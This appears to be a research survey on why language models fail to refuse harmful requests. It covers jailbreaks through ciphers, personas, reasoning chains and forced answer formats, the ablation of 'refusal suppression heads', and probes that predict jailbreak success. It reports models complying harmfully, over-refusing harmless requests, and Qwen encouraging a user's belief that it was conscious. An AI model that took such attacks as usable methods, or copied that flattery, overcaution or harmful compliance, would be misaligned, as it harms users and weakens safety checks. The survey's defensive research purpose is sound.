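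Gao and colleagues tested the boundary of the region where the model refuses by moving the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. The refusal rate started above 99 percent and fell as the distance grew, dropping sharply over a narrow range that they treat as the region's edge. A random direction has almost no component along any particular harmfulness direction, so a lower harm score at that layer can't be the main reason for the drop. As they suggest, the model may refuse only when activations are close to those of familiar harmful prompts, but a large random shift may also have garbled the answers. Moving the activations of harmless requests by the same distance would show how much of the model's ordinary ability survives.

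Their defense squeezes extreme values back toward the average. For one number x in an activation, the new value is

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big) + \mu$$

where μ is the average for the layer, and α and β set how strongly the function squeezes. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.2 hardly changes, while a value of 6 becomes about 1.99. This doesn't isolate a safety-relevant part of the shift, because it limits any number that is unusually large or small.

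The defense raised the rate at which Vicuna 7B resisted GCG, an attack that adds nonsense text, from 4 to 100 percent. Against three other types of jailbreak, the rate rose from 6–30 percent to 44–76 percent. These main Vicuna results average about 70 percent across the four attacks, well below the paper's headline average of over 98 percent. Scores for ordinary answers barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5.

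After the defense, all the jailbreak activations fell inside the harmful region, but a function that compresses activations would tend to produce that result anyway. The model also refused more often while remaining useful, which is better evidence for limiting extreme activations as a defense. It doesn't show whether jailbreaks succeed because they cross a safety boundary. Gao and colleagues tested only single requests and left conversations to later work.

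### An axis for the assistant's character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of conversations, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training makes it answer as a helpful AI assistant by default. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from that default character.

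They asked each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, using five system prompts and 240 questions per character. A second model removed answers that did not fit the role. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, then computed

$$v = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \mu_{\text{characters}}$$

where the first average comes from the model's default answers to the same questions. The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the direction along which the characters varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

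The researchers had three commercial models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their default character when helping with coding and writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Qwen moved away from the default as a user became convinced that it was conscious, and eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

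A model can leave its default character without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns that assigned a role, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers were more common when the first answer was further from the Assistant end of the axis, and rare when it was near that end. But the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

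### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the movement contributes to harm with activation capping, which acts only when a projection falls below a threshold τ:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here v has length 1. If τ is 2 and an activation projects to 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis and brings the projection up to 2. An activation that projects to 3 doesn't change. They capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later part of each model.

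The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful character. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to such prompts 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent for the same kinds of question without the character. Capping reduced harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 percent, so a rate of 80 percent, for example, would fall to about 32 percent.

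Overall performance didn't fall on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold based partly on results from these jailbreaks and tests.

The evidence for long conversations comes from a handful of case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages to capped models. Qwen stopped encouraging the user's belief that Qwen was conscious, and Llama recognized signs of suicidal distress that it had missed before. The original failures were serious, but most involved bad advice and misplaced encouragement, not requests that a model should simply refuse. Even for harmful questions, steering toward the Assistant usually made models give a harmless answer instead of refusing. The axis therefore has different effects from a refusal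 direction, and by itself it is weak evidence of whether the model recognized the harm.

### Separating length from content

The drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations could come from their length or from what users said in the later turns. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the change in position from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back from the role of a criminal to the Assistant range. Qwen had answered all the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of its attempts.

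Some drift may instead come from declining attention to the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted from an assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li and colleagues attributed the drift to this decline in attention. Repeating the system prompt late in a conversation should help with drift that has this cause, but it should help less with drift caused by the latest message.

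A researcher could test how a conversation affects refusal by placing the same harmful request after a long emotional conversation, after an equally long one about coding, and on its own. They would also place a harmless request with similar wording in each of these settings. If the model refused the harmful request after the coding conversation but not after the emotional one, length alone couldn't explain the difference.

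Capping could then help show which link failed. In Qwen, the cap acts only from layer 46 of 64 onward, so it can't change the harm score at an earlier layer as long as the transcript stays the same. Suppose the harmful request scores well above the harmless one at layer 30 after the emotional conversation, but the model answers both. If capping restores refusal of the harmful request alone, and equally large changes in random directions don't, the conversation has caused an action failure. If the two scores instead overlap at every layer and token where they separate in plain text, the conversation has probably weakened recognition.

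## Following the refusal signal through reasoning and answer formats

The procedure for classifying failures left open the case where a request scores high on both harm and refusal when the user's message ends, but the model still gives a harmful answer. Something later must have weakened the refusal signal. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the signal has many tokens over which to weaken. A strict answer format can also prevent refusal, even when the model does no reasoning. Researchers investigate both cases by measuring the refusal signal at each token, then identifying which components lower it.

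### A sharp drop before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse. Their examples were harmful AdvBench requests that the model refused and harmless UltraChat conversations that it answered. The probe takes the last layer's activation h at the final token of the template that closes the reasoning, and computes

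$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. It classified more than 95 percent of new examples from the same sources correctly. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In models with poor safety results, the score rose gradually, stayed high through much of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models from the same family. Qwen3's reasoning models and Phi-4-Reasoning, which did better on the safety tests, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and refusals became more common.

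Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. Their evidence that the refusal score drops is better than their evidence that the models intended to refuse. The probe was trained only on closing tokens, so applying it to ordinary words in the middle of the reasoning is extrapolation. It was also trained to separate refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, so a high score may only mean that the topic is harmful. A model that recognized the harm but never leaned toward refusal could produce the same high score and later drop, because activations at closing tokens depend more on what the model is about to do than on whether the request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues found.

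A better probe would be trained on tokens inside the reasoning to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered. The plots also need careful reading because Yin and colleagues rescaled every sequence to 100 positions. In a 2,000-token sequence, each position covers 20 tokens, while the closing template has only a few. It is safer to line up sequences at fixed points, such as the last user token, the first word of the reasoning, each closing token and the first word of the answer.

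### The attention heads that lower the score

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that move information between tokens separately. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head contributes to the probe's result. If o is what head j adds to the stream at the token where the score drops, its contribution is

$$s_j = w^{\top}o_j + b$$

Since b is the same for every head, it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose the value inside σ would be 2 without a group of heads, which means an 88 percent chance of refusal. If those heads together subtract 4, the value becomes −2 and the chance falls to 12 percent.

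Yin and colleagues found that a small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score, and named them refusal suppression heads. The calculation counts only a head's direct contribution, not its effects through later layers, so the researchers also ablated the heads. Ablating 3 percent of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 3 percent would be about 31 heads.

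The ablation shows that these heads matter for harmful answers, but they may normally help begin any answer the user asks for. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers would help test this, as would counting how many harmless requests the model refuses after the ablation. The measure of success also counts garbled text as safe, and the researchers avoided ablating 10 percent of heads during generation because the text might become incoherent.

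### Repair with 700 examples

If a model loses a refusal that it had nearly reached, a little training might be enough to restore it. Yin and colleagues scored each of about 40,000 safety training examples by how far the refusal score fell, from its peak I during the reasoning to its final value I′:

$$\text{misalignment score} = I - I'$$

They fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 examples with the largest drops. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to direct requests from JailbreakBench and adversarial requests from WildJailbreak.

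| Training examples | Llama 8B, direct | Qwen 7B, direct | Llama 8B, adversarial | Qwen 7B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,616 chosen by a moderation model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement and reduced general ability less than training on the full set. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for the full set.

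This doesn't show that the drop is a good way to choose examples, because 700 random ones might have worked as well. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report results for the same two models trained on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples chosen without using the drop. Harmful answers on the StrongReject benchmark fell from 37.3 to 0.3 percent in the Llama model and from 49.2 to 0.2 percent in the Qwen model. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose sharply on XSTest, from 5.2 to 25.2 percent in the Llama model and from 13.2 to 41.6 percent in the Qwen model. A small training set can evidently reduce harmful answers even when the drop isn't used to choose it. The results for the 700 examples don't include over-refusal.

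### Disagreement about where refusal weakens

Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped most at the first token of the reasoning, not the last. They derived refusal vectors from attention heads in ordinary chat models and measured activations along those vectors in reasoning models from the same families. The gap between the two kinds of model widened when generation began, by 189 percent of the average signal in the distilled Llama 8B but only 20 percent in the distilled Qwen 7B.

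The comparison is uneven because a chat model begins its refusal at that token, while a reasoning model begins its reasoning there. Most of the reasoning started with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. The drop could therefore mostly reflect how these models open their reasoning.

Changing the first token of the reasoning affects how often models give harmful answers. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers on StrongReject from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in Llama and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in Qwen. A trained artificial token in the same place cut them to 2.2 and 4.8 percent, but a trained token at the start of the prompt didn't help. A different opening also changes the text that follows, so these results don't prove that the intervention restored a signal the model had lost.

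*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that a probe on activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether a model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across Qwen3 8B, OLMo-3 7B, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. A classifier given only the token's text did little better than chance. Activations for refusals and non-refusals became harder to separate in the middle of the reasoning and easier again at the end.

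They then tested how much the rest of the reasoning could change. They cut each chain of thought at several points and generated eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the remaining variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. For comparison, a constant refusal rate of 95 percent gives 0.19. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) also points to early settling, since predictions of harmfulness in seven models stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

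An outcome that settles early is compatible with a late cliff. The model has to close its reasoning before each of the eight answers, and the suppression heads act at those closing tokens. If these heads nearly always overrode the refusal signal, the answers would agree at every cut, however high the refusal score had been beforehand. The models also differ, since Qwen3 and Phi-4-Reasoning were among those with little or no cliff. Running the cutting experiment on the distilled models would show whether their answers settle early too.

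### Misalignment induced by reasoning

Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared in the same model. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers from 15.4 to 22.9 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.6 to 23.1 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. They call this reasoning-induced misalignment.

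Two of their probes are directly relevant to the cliff. The first separated harmful from harmless requests, and the second separated harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. In Qwen3 4B, the first probe could detect harm throughout, with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, the second could detect refusal at the empty space where the reasoning would have been. With reasoning on, refused and answered requests overlapped inside the chain of thought.

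The refusal signal disappeared once both groups were harmful, which supports interpreting the high scores before the cliff as recognition of harm. This support is limited because Yan and colleagues used a different model and averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a brief signal.

They also found attention heads, mostly in lower layers, that support refusal and attend to the empty reasoning space when the model begins its answer. Ablating them weakened the refusal signal more than ablating random heads did. These heads are therefore unlikely to be the suppression heads, which sit in deeper layers and weaken the signal.

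When Ri and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, the usual outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. Reasoning made three models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse, on both harmful and harmless requests. It seems to change how readily these models refuse without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Yan and colleagues use the same name for an effect of training. Fine-tuning eight models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of about 5 percentage points, while training on similar text that required only copying had almost no effect. The style of reasoning had a larger effect. Training on solutions rewritten to include shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, raised the rate by about 15 points, compared with about 2 for solutions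 rewritten to avoid shortcuts.

Part of the explanation may be that refusal and mathematics use some of the same neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. Setting the neurons most associated with refusal to zero raised harmful answers by 13.3 points and lowered math accuracy by 18.2. Setting random neurons to zero lowered harmful answers by 2.2 points and math accuracy by 7.3. Training on mathematics could therefore damage refusal by changing shared weights. This differs from the cliff, where the weights stay fixed and the signal changes within a single answer.

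### What the written reasoning adds

Investigators can also read the reasoning itself. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behavior in reasoning, distinguishes two patterns. In the first, the reasoning states that a request is harmful but the model overrides the objection, which looks like an action failure. In the second, the reasoning presents the request as acceptable, for instance because it is educational. This could be a representation failure that develops during the reasoning, or an excuse for a decision already made.

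We can't tell which it is from the text alone. In one case in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, the model planned to avoid harmful content and then produced it, and a moderation model rated the reasoning safe and the answer harmful. Ri and colleagues found swings between favoring refusal and favoring compliance in 15 to 34 percent of chains of thought, but 71 to 92 percent of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

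But the reasoning text can also partly determine whether the model refuses. In an R1-distilled Llama model, *Beyond a Single Direction* found that reasoning written under steering still reversed 48 percent of refusals after the researchers had stopped steering. Experiments that change activations during the reasoning therefore need two tests, one with the original text held fixed and one with the model free to write new reasoning. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a change in the answer came from the activations, the new text or both.

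### When the answer must be one letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers removed the options to make open-ended versions and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with Qwen's reasoning turned off. They measured refusal in Llama as the probability that its answer would begin with "I". In the open-ended test, 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7 percent of its other answers.

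For 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was still about 0.5 when the options were present. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. A sentence that only introduced the item as a multiple-choice question had much less effect. Results were similar for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

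The researchers then used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. With multiple-choice options, the correct letter became likely in Llama around layers 15 to 18 of 32. Without the options, the refusal word gained probability gradually from about layer 11. At layer 11, activations for open-ended questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

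To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers ablated the ten heads that most directly raised the probability of the four letters. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the refusal measure rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. The researchers don't explain why the refusal measure started below the 0.05 in the earlier comparison. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. For Qwen, the main text reports a smaller return of refusal but the appendix reports none, and the researchers make the causal claim only for Llama. They also list as a limitation that refusal doesn't return under a system prompt that forces a letter, but they don't make clear whether this applies to Llama.

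Even in Llama, the ablation brought the measure back to only about a tenth of its level without the instruction. Some of that rise may have come from the letters becoming less likely, which makes every other word more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. Ablating random heads doesn't control for this because it barely affects the letters. Comparing "I" with an ordinary opening such as "The" would show whether the refusal opening gained more probability than other words.

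These heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11. The instruction must already have affected the computation by layer 11. The late heads may help write the letter after an earlier process has kept refusal from forming.

### What multiple-choice hazard tests measure

Llama answered the multiple-choice questions correctly about as often when it refused the open-ended version as when it didn't. The multiple-choice score therefore measures what the model knows, but not whether it would give that knowledge to a user. The format is useful for measuring knowledge because refusals would otherwise hide some of it. Two models could both score 70 percent on WMDP while one refuses nearly all the open-ended questions and the other refuses none.

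Evaluators making claims about safe behavior should also test the open-ended versions and report refusals separately from correct answers. The two versions aren't exactly equivalent, since removing the options meant rewording between 13 and 43 percent of the questions, depending on the subject. In the open-ended test, Llama refused in about 10 percent of its responses and Qwen in just over 1 percent. Not every answer is a safety failure, though, because a model may reasonably answer some of these questions.

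### One mechanism or one description

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that when someone supplies the opening words of a model's answer, the model still represents the harm, but this no longer leads it to refuse, apparently because it is just continuing the text. Ordinary text continuation might also explain the other cases, without any component that specifically suppresses refusal. After an instruction to reply with a letter, the likely next token is a letter, and after a chain of thought closes, an answer usually follows.

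So far, it is clearer that the cases fit the same description than that they share a mechanism. In the distilled models, the refusal score drops at the end of the reasoning, whereas under the letter instruction the signal is already weak in early layers. Even the description is incomplete for the letter instruction, because the study measured a refusal direction but no harm score. Harm would be simple to measure if the instruction came after the question, because tokens can't attend to later tokens and the instruction therefore couldn't change the harm score at the question's last token. The study always placed the instruction before the question.

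A cross-test on one model could distinguish between the explanations. The distilled Llama 8B is a good candidate because it has a refusal cliff and can answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers would identify the heads that lower refusal at the end of the reasoning and, separately, those that lower it when the model is told to answer with a letter. They would then ablate each set in both settings, using random heads from the same layers and harmless requests with similar wording as controls.

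| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Either set restores refusal of harmful requests in both settings | The two failures share components that suppress refusal |
| Each set restores refusal only in its own setting | The mechanisms differ, although the failures look alike |
| Ablation makes the model refuse harmless requests just as often | The heads affect willingness to answer in general |
| The same heads favor a letter or an answer in the pretrained model too | Ordinary text continuation outweighs refusal |

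The last two results could occur with either of the others, so the experiment needs all four comparisons. The reasoning text should stay fixed while the heads are off. If the model wrote new reasoning, a refusal might come from the new text even when the heads had no direct effect on the answer.

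## Judging whether internal accounts predict failures in advance

Most internal accounts of refusal failures began with a failure that someone had already found. Researchers who know how a model answered can usually find something in its activations that fits, and several accounts may fit equally well. An account is more useful if researchers can use it to predict where a model will fail before they see its answers. Barez and colleagues list prediction among the aims of mechanistic interpretability and cite recent calls for falsifiable claims.

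### Explanation, held-out prediction and forecast

Readers can grade the evidence for an account by what researchers knew when they proposed it. An explanation covers a failure they already knew about. For example, Zou and colleagues started from LLaVA's unsafe answers to picture requests, then looked for a shift in its activations. A held-out prediction covers new cases of a known kind, so researchers develop the account on some jailbreaks or languages and test it on others they set aside. A forecast names a kind of failure that nobody has reported yet, and researchers test for it afterwards.

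Whether a prediction counts as a forecast depends on how broadly one defines a kind of failure. If researchers already know that a model fails in Yoruba, a failure in Bashkir is a new case of a known kind. But predicting that a blank image would make Pixtral give more harmful answers, before anyone had tried one, would have been a forecast.

The table counts only predictions about whether a model refuses or answers. It therefore excludes Ivanova's held-out test on three new languages, which tested whether ablating a direction would remove refusals rather than which requests the model would answer. Each failure or account was public by the date listed, so older examples may exist.

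| Shift | Failure known by | Internal account by | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | July 2023 (*Jailbroken*) | 2025 (Wang and colleagues, in 14 languages) | Explanation |
| Cipher | July 2023 (*Jailbroken*) | 2025 (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*) | Explanation |
| Fragmentation | July 2023 (*Jailbroken*) | March 2025 (Lindsey and colleagues) | Held-out prediction, for one prompt |
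| Image | June 2024 (a survey of multimodal jailbreaks) | 2025 (Zou and colleagues) | Explanation |
| Persona | April 2023 (prompts that users shared online) | June 2024 (preprint by Ball and colleagues) | Held-out prediction, with mixed results |
| Reasoning | 2025 (Yan and colleagues) | 2025 (the same study) | Held-out prediction |
| Answer format | July 2023 (*Jailbroken*) | 2026 (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) | Explanation |

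The survey in the image row is *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024). The cipher study tested its probe on an unfamiliar type of cipher, but the probe was meant to detect harm, not to predict refusal.

The grade for reasoning is based on Ri and colleagues' probe of the activation at the first reasoning token, which they compared with a baseline that used only that token's text. A classifier given the whole prompt would be harder to beat, because the activation can also contain information from the whole prompt.

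None of the accounts in the table includes a forecast, though researchers may have made one elsewhere, perhaps inside an AI company that didn't publish it. The closest example here is Anthropic's follow-up on the prompt that supplied a weapon's name in pieces. The team's graph implied that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse even if the request were harmless, and Haiku did refuse a harmless version. This is impressive because someone who saw only the original refusal would have had no reason to expect it. But the result comes from one prompt, and over-refusal was already a familiar failure.

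### A prediction made without looking inside

*Jailbroken* appears in four rows of the table, and it explains the failures without using activations. It attributes them to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete when a refusal conflicts with something else the model learned to do, such as following a harmless instruction about style or continuing a text naturally. Mismatched generalization is the gap between what pretraining and safety training cover, so it predicts failures wherever a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover.

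The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests, presented in 30 different ways. Most of these ways were designed around the two causes. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. The researchers read every answer and marked it as harmful, a refusal or unclear. The table shows the results for two encodings, in percent.

| Model and format | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
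|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain text | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16 | 22 | 62 |

GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand Base64, while GPT-4 understood it and refused less often than in plain text. As the account predicts, the more capable model was more dangerous in this format. GPT-4's ROT13 results also fit the account, since only 12 of its 32 answers were clear but five of those were harmful. Its limited understanding of the cipher probably kept the number of harmful answers down.

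However, the Base64 results depended heavily on the format of the answer. The prompts had encoded the request and also asked for an encoded reply. When only the request was in Base64, harmful answers fell to 9 percent in GPT-4 and from 38 percent to zero in Claude. If the attack worked just because safety training didn't cover Base64 input, encoding the request should have been enough. The researchers suggest that the model's own partly decoded words influence whether it then refuses, which resembles what Lindsey and colleagues later found when Haiku wrote out a word.

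The account did well on new requests. The researchers tested their three most successful methods on 317 harmful requests that they hadn't seen while designing the attacks. The strongest combination produced harmful answers to 93 percent of them in GPT-4 and 87 percent in Claude. This held-out test comes close to a forecast because the researchers had used the two causes in their account to devise some of the methods.

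They also wrote that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably, and that this would create a new opening for attacks. Gross and colleagues have since found that GPT-5 writes common words almost perfectly in ten ciphers. This supports the part of the prediction about ability but doesn't settle the part about safety, because Gross and colleagues used only harmless words. The word "might" also made the original prediction a weak one.

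More generally, mismatched generalization is hard to use as a predictor because one has to know what safety training covered, and developers don't publish all of that data. An investigator who infers a gap in the training from a failure is only explaining the failure after the fact. Some later work tries to make the idea more specific. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by the domains of language that training covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model resists separately succeed in combination.

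An account based on gaps in training also doesn't obviously explain why a model would become stricter on unfamiliar input, as several models did when a blank image made them refuse far more harmless requests. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, but it also refused a harmless control request inside them. The researchers took its resistance as a sign that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. The account can't predict how far such a refusal will spread, but measurements of harm and refusal signals might.

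The researchers had no access to the models' internals, so they describe their evidence for the two causes as indirect. The internal and behavioral accounts can be compatible as explanations of a failure. Mismatched generalization identifies where training left a gap, and an internal account may show whether the gap affects recognition or the decision to refuse. The two accounts can still compete as predictors, and the behavioral one takes much less work to apply.

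### Predicting success for a new type of jailbreak

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether activations can predict which jailbreaks will work. They tried 35 types of attack with 300 harmful requests on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. An automated judge labeled the answers. They then trained linear and more complex probes on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

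When the training data included every type of attack, the main probes were more than 80 percent accurate in two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70 percent accurate in Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful types of attack and left out one at a time. On the type left out, average accuracy was usually below 70 percent, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. Results were consistently better for Ministral, which they describe as a model without safety fine-tuning.

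They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. The probes may instead have partly learned to recognize the type of attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate across attack types was 4 percent, but the best type reached 40 percent, so a probe could predict well just by recognizing the best type's template. That would not help it predict whether a new type would succeed, even if all the jailbreaks worked by weakening the same harm signal.

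The samples of successful attacks were also small in the models that resisted most attacks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack type worked on only 14 percent of 300 requests, so results for any single type left out of training rest on at most about 42 successes.

Shifting activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with successful attacks made harmful answers more common, and shifting them the opposite way made such answers rarer, without much loss on a test of general knowledge. The features the probes found therefore affect whether known attacks succeed, although they don't reliably predict whether new ones will. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

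Tests of other detectors are easier. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses internal representations to distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but its training and test prompts mostly involve the same approaches, such as role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. The researchers leave other families of attack to future work.

### When a low harm score predicts an answer

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* tested whether a score trained to detect harm could predict which jailbreak attacks would succeed. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 100 harmful requests in plain form and inside jailbreak templates. The templates raised the share of harmful answers from 5 to 27 percent. For the requests in templates, the score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.220, meaning that a successful attack usually scored lower than a failed one.

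With a cutoff that flagged 5.7 percent of harmless prompts, a filter that blocks high harm scores stopped only 4 of the 27 successful attacks, compared with 42.5 percent of the attacks that would have failed anyway. The score looks more useful for diagnosis, since using low scores to predict success would have given an AUROC of 0.78. This fits the idea that some jailbreaks work because the model recognizes less harm in the request, though the score may also contain some of the refusal signal.

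The reversed prediction wouldn't work equally well everywhere. The researchers paired scores from three models with answers from three models, and the reversal was clear in six of the nine combinations. In the other three, the confidence interval included 0.5. All three involved answers from Mistral, which already gave harmful answers to 68 percent of the plain requests. A rule based on low scores would need to be tested on new data, since its direction comes from these results.

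A classifier that used the same internal measurements but was trained on successes and failures worked better, with an AUROC of 0.875 on families of templates left out of its training. This looks much better than Kirch and colleagues' results for new types of attack, but the five families were all templates around the same requests. Two families accounted for 21 of the 27 successes, and the other three had only two each. A second automated judge counted only 14 successes. The researchers do not claim that their classifier would transfer to a very different kind of attack.

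On WildJailbreak, the internal classifier had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a text-only baseline that used word frequencies. Activations improved the predictions, but the words alone were enough to get most of the improvement over guessing.

### Predicting failures in another model

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied whether a jailbreak found in one model will work in another, using 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and generated ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The paper measured a jailbreak's strength in one model by its average score, and counted it as successful in another model if the best of the ten answers there scored at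 least 0.5.

To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations, separately in each model. If G is the set of all these neighboring pairs in one model and G′ is the set in the other, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Suppose 50 of the 100 neighbors of every instruction are the same in both models. Each instruction then has 150 different neighbors across the two models, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure uses only which prompts are close together, so it works even when the two models' activations have different lengths.

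Whenever two models were very similar by this measure, a jailbreak's strength in one predicted its success in the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also shared vulnerabilities. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues therefore argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just the failure of safety training to generalize. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training. Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, and included refusals the first model had generated itself. The two models' representations became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them, even though the first model never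 saw the second's responses to harmful requests. But imitation could also have passed on abilities that safety training didn't cover, so mismatched generalization remains a possible explanation.

Predictions can also come from behavior alone. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected answers from 79 commercial and open models to 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful. They converted the answers into lists of numbers and built a map on which models with similar answers are close together. They then used a new model's neighbors on the map to estimate how often it would comply with attacks. They tested this on 200 random splits of the models, each with 50 for training and 29 for testing.

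One task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the vulnerable models and flags few others. Guessing scores about 0.25. With 50 prompts per model, 98 percent fewer than the full test, the map scored 0.87, and combining it with direct measurement raised the score to 0.94.

Direct measurement means trying the 50 prompts and counting how many the model answers. Direct measurement received 84 percent of the weight in the combination on average, so most of the main result comes from testing the model. The map helps most when there are five prompts or fewer. Harmless prompts worked about as well as the typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the map captures a model's general caution. The main measure counted nearly any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success,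 including useless answers, though a second judge gave similar rankings.

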